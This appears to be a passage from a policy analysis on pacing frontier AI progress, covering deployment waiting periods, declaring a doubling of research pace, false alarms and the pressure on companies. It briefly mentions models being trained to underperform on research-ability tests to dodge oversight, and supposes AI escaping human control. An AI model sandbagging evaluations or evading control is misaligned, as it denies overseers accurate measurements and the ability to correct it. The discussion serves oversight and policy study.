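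*share of speed lost = 1 − 2^(−W/d)*

| Wait | Pace doubles every year | Pace doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 5% |
| 60 days | 11% | 20% |
| 90 days | 16% | 29% |
| 9 months | 41% | 65% |

If the pace isn't rising, there is no loss from waiting. The AI Futures Project, which suggests the nine-month wait, thinks people who doubt rapid self-improvement might accept one because they would expect little loss. The public would also probably get new models before the company's own researchers could use them.

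The shorter waits don't buy much time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how far they would push back two milestones:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

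These are medians of wide ranges, and the first row generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

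In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates a longer delay of 84 days, from six waits of 14 days each, assuming that AI escapes human control after six more generations and that no progress happens during the waits. Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate and objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same.

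Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by six weeks, to January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying he is willing to extend the delay if safety and security work has not progressed enough by then. In Lifland's modelling, the six weeks delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

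A waiting period needs rules for when the clock starts and which models it covers. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting the clock on the day the developer sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the exact model. The wait begins at 10 days and might rise to 90. It covers any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a company can't avoid the wait by splitting a large improvement into small steps. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named model early to deal with a specific incident.

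A company could still secretly use a new model on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland therefore argues that waiting periods need the same compute audits as caps.

### A true alarm and two false ones

Suppose a company trains eight models a year and keeps each one out of capabilities research for 14 days. When the odds reach 20 to 1 in favor of a doubling, the company makes a provisional judgment that it has happened, extends the wait to 60 days and brings in outside reviewers. A formal declaration requires odds of 1,000 to 1 and a four-month review.

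If the pace doubles on 1 January 2027, the odds reach 27 to 1 with the fourth model on 1 July, and the company makes its call. The odds pass 1,000 to 1 with the sixth model on 1 October. Because the review is already under way, the declaration can follow on 1 November. If the company waited for the stronger evidence before starting the review, the declaration would come on 1 February 2028.

Now suppose the pace didn't change and the first four scores were lucky. If the next two models score exactly on the old trend, the odds of a doubling fall below 2 to 1 and then to about 30 to 1 against. The company withdraws its call on 1 October. A one-off jump takes longer to recognise. If a better training method has permanently raised scores by 7.5 points, the evidence doesn't clearly favour a jump over a lasting speedup until 1 January 2028.

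The table assumes a review team equivalent to two and a half full-time people, the size of METR's at Anthropic. It also assumes that AI's help doubles the pace every year in the true case and every five years in the false ones.

| | Pace doubled | Lucky scores | One-off jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional call | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Outcome | Declared 1 November | Withdrawn 1 October | Withdrawn 1 January 2028 |
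| Work for reviewers | 10 person-months | 7 or 8 person-months | 10 person-months |
| Delay to progress from the longer wait | About 10 days | 1 or 2 days | About 3 days |
| Delay if the company stopped capabilities research instead | 4 months | 3 months | 6 months |

The longer wait does little harm when the alarm is false, but it also gains little time when the alarm is true. Most of the benefit comes from having reviewers inside the company from July and declaring the milestone three months earlier. Stopping research would gain much more time. But with one false alarm every two and a half years, each stopping research for three months, the company could lose a tenth of its research time to false alarms.

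### The case for waiting

Credibility is one reason to wait. The NBER's committee avoids announcing anything it might have to retract, and people may ignore the next warning about AI after two retractions. Publishing the odds with each declaration would help, since a declaration made at 20 to 1 should sometimes be wrong. But many people would still remember only the headline, which is a good reason for the first step to be undramatic, such as a review.

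False alarms may also do harm. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting AI and later resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about slowing down, and argues that the US has room to do so because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which matters more than a lead of a few months. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including China pooling its chips or US export controls breaking down. The AI Futures Project adds that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to copy. These arguments matter for a pause of several months, but they have little bearing on a provisional call that delays progress by a few days.

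Waiting for an official date can also be politically risky. IFP warns that if serious harm appears before governments have prepared, they may react with a crude measure such as a ban on data centres.

Quick indicators are also easy to misread or manipulate. Anthropic says its eightfold rise in code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and expects that its staff's median estimate of four times the output was somewhat high. A company that wants to avoid new duties might train its models to do badly on tests of research ability. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on research tasks and searching the company's records for signs of it. Requiring two different kinds of evidence before declaring a milestone would also make manipulation harder.

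The hardest problem is pressure from the company. Crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that the company gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause. Williams and Freund prefer this to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they point out that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting.

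A provisional call would face the same pressure for as long as it was in force. One remedy is to settle in advance what evidence would end it, such as two models back on the old trend, so that a company can't just decide that the danger has passed. Another is to let an outside body make the call. Keeping the consequences light also reduces the pressure, but the worked example shows how little protection light measures may give. It therefore makes sense to wait until the date is settled before imposing a long pause, but much less sense to wait before starting a review or a somewhat longer delay.

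### Whether to use rates at all

Some researchers would not make anything depend on the pace of progress. Bodkin and colleagues describe most measures of research automation as lagging indicators, and ask what value would count as too much automation. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish such measures but have not proposed values at which limits would apply. An auditor could much more easily verify when a model finished training and what share of compute was spent on research.

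The other common alternative is to judge each model's safety before a company may use it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to braking only when a car nears a cliff. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected. Westover also expects that reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements and give in to pressure to continue.

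Inputs have their own drawbacks as triggers. As algorithms improve, the same compute produces more progress, so a strict cap could become loose within a year. The AI Futures Project concedes that a constant cap gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when that time is less valuable than it would be later. It would use a capability index such as the ECI to adjust the caps. Measuring the pace of progress would then show whether the rules were working, and a measurement lag of some months would do less harm because the rules would already be in force.

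The US proposals of late 2026 differ on whether to wait for a threshold before acting. Under Amodei's outline for legislation, companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the waiting period would also apply model by model. Neither step would depend on finding that progress has doubled. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require companies to slow down now, with little preparation. IFP prefers to wait for a threshold, after which companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. It leaves the thresholds for later analysis and lists as an open question how long policymakers would have to decide. If officials chose a rate of progress as the threshold, they would face the same declaration lag as Anthropic.

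Amodei also wants evaluators to work permanently inside AI companies, with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a US government agreement on AI, advocated similar steps across the industry. Evaluators already inside a company could shorten the lag for any threshold, because they could examine each model's results as they arrived. METR, by contrast, began its assessment of Anthropic only after the July cut-off.
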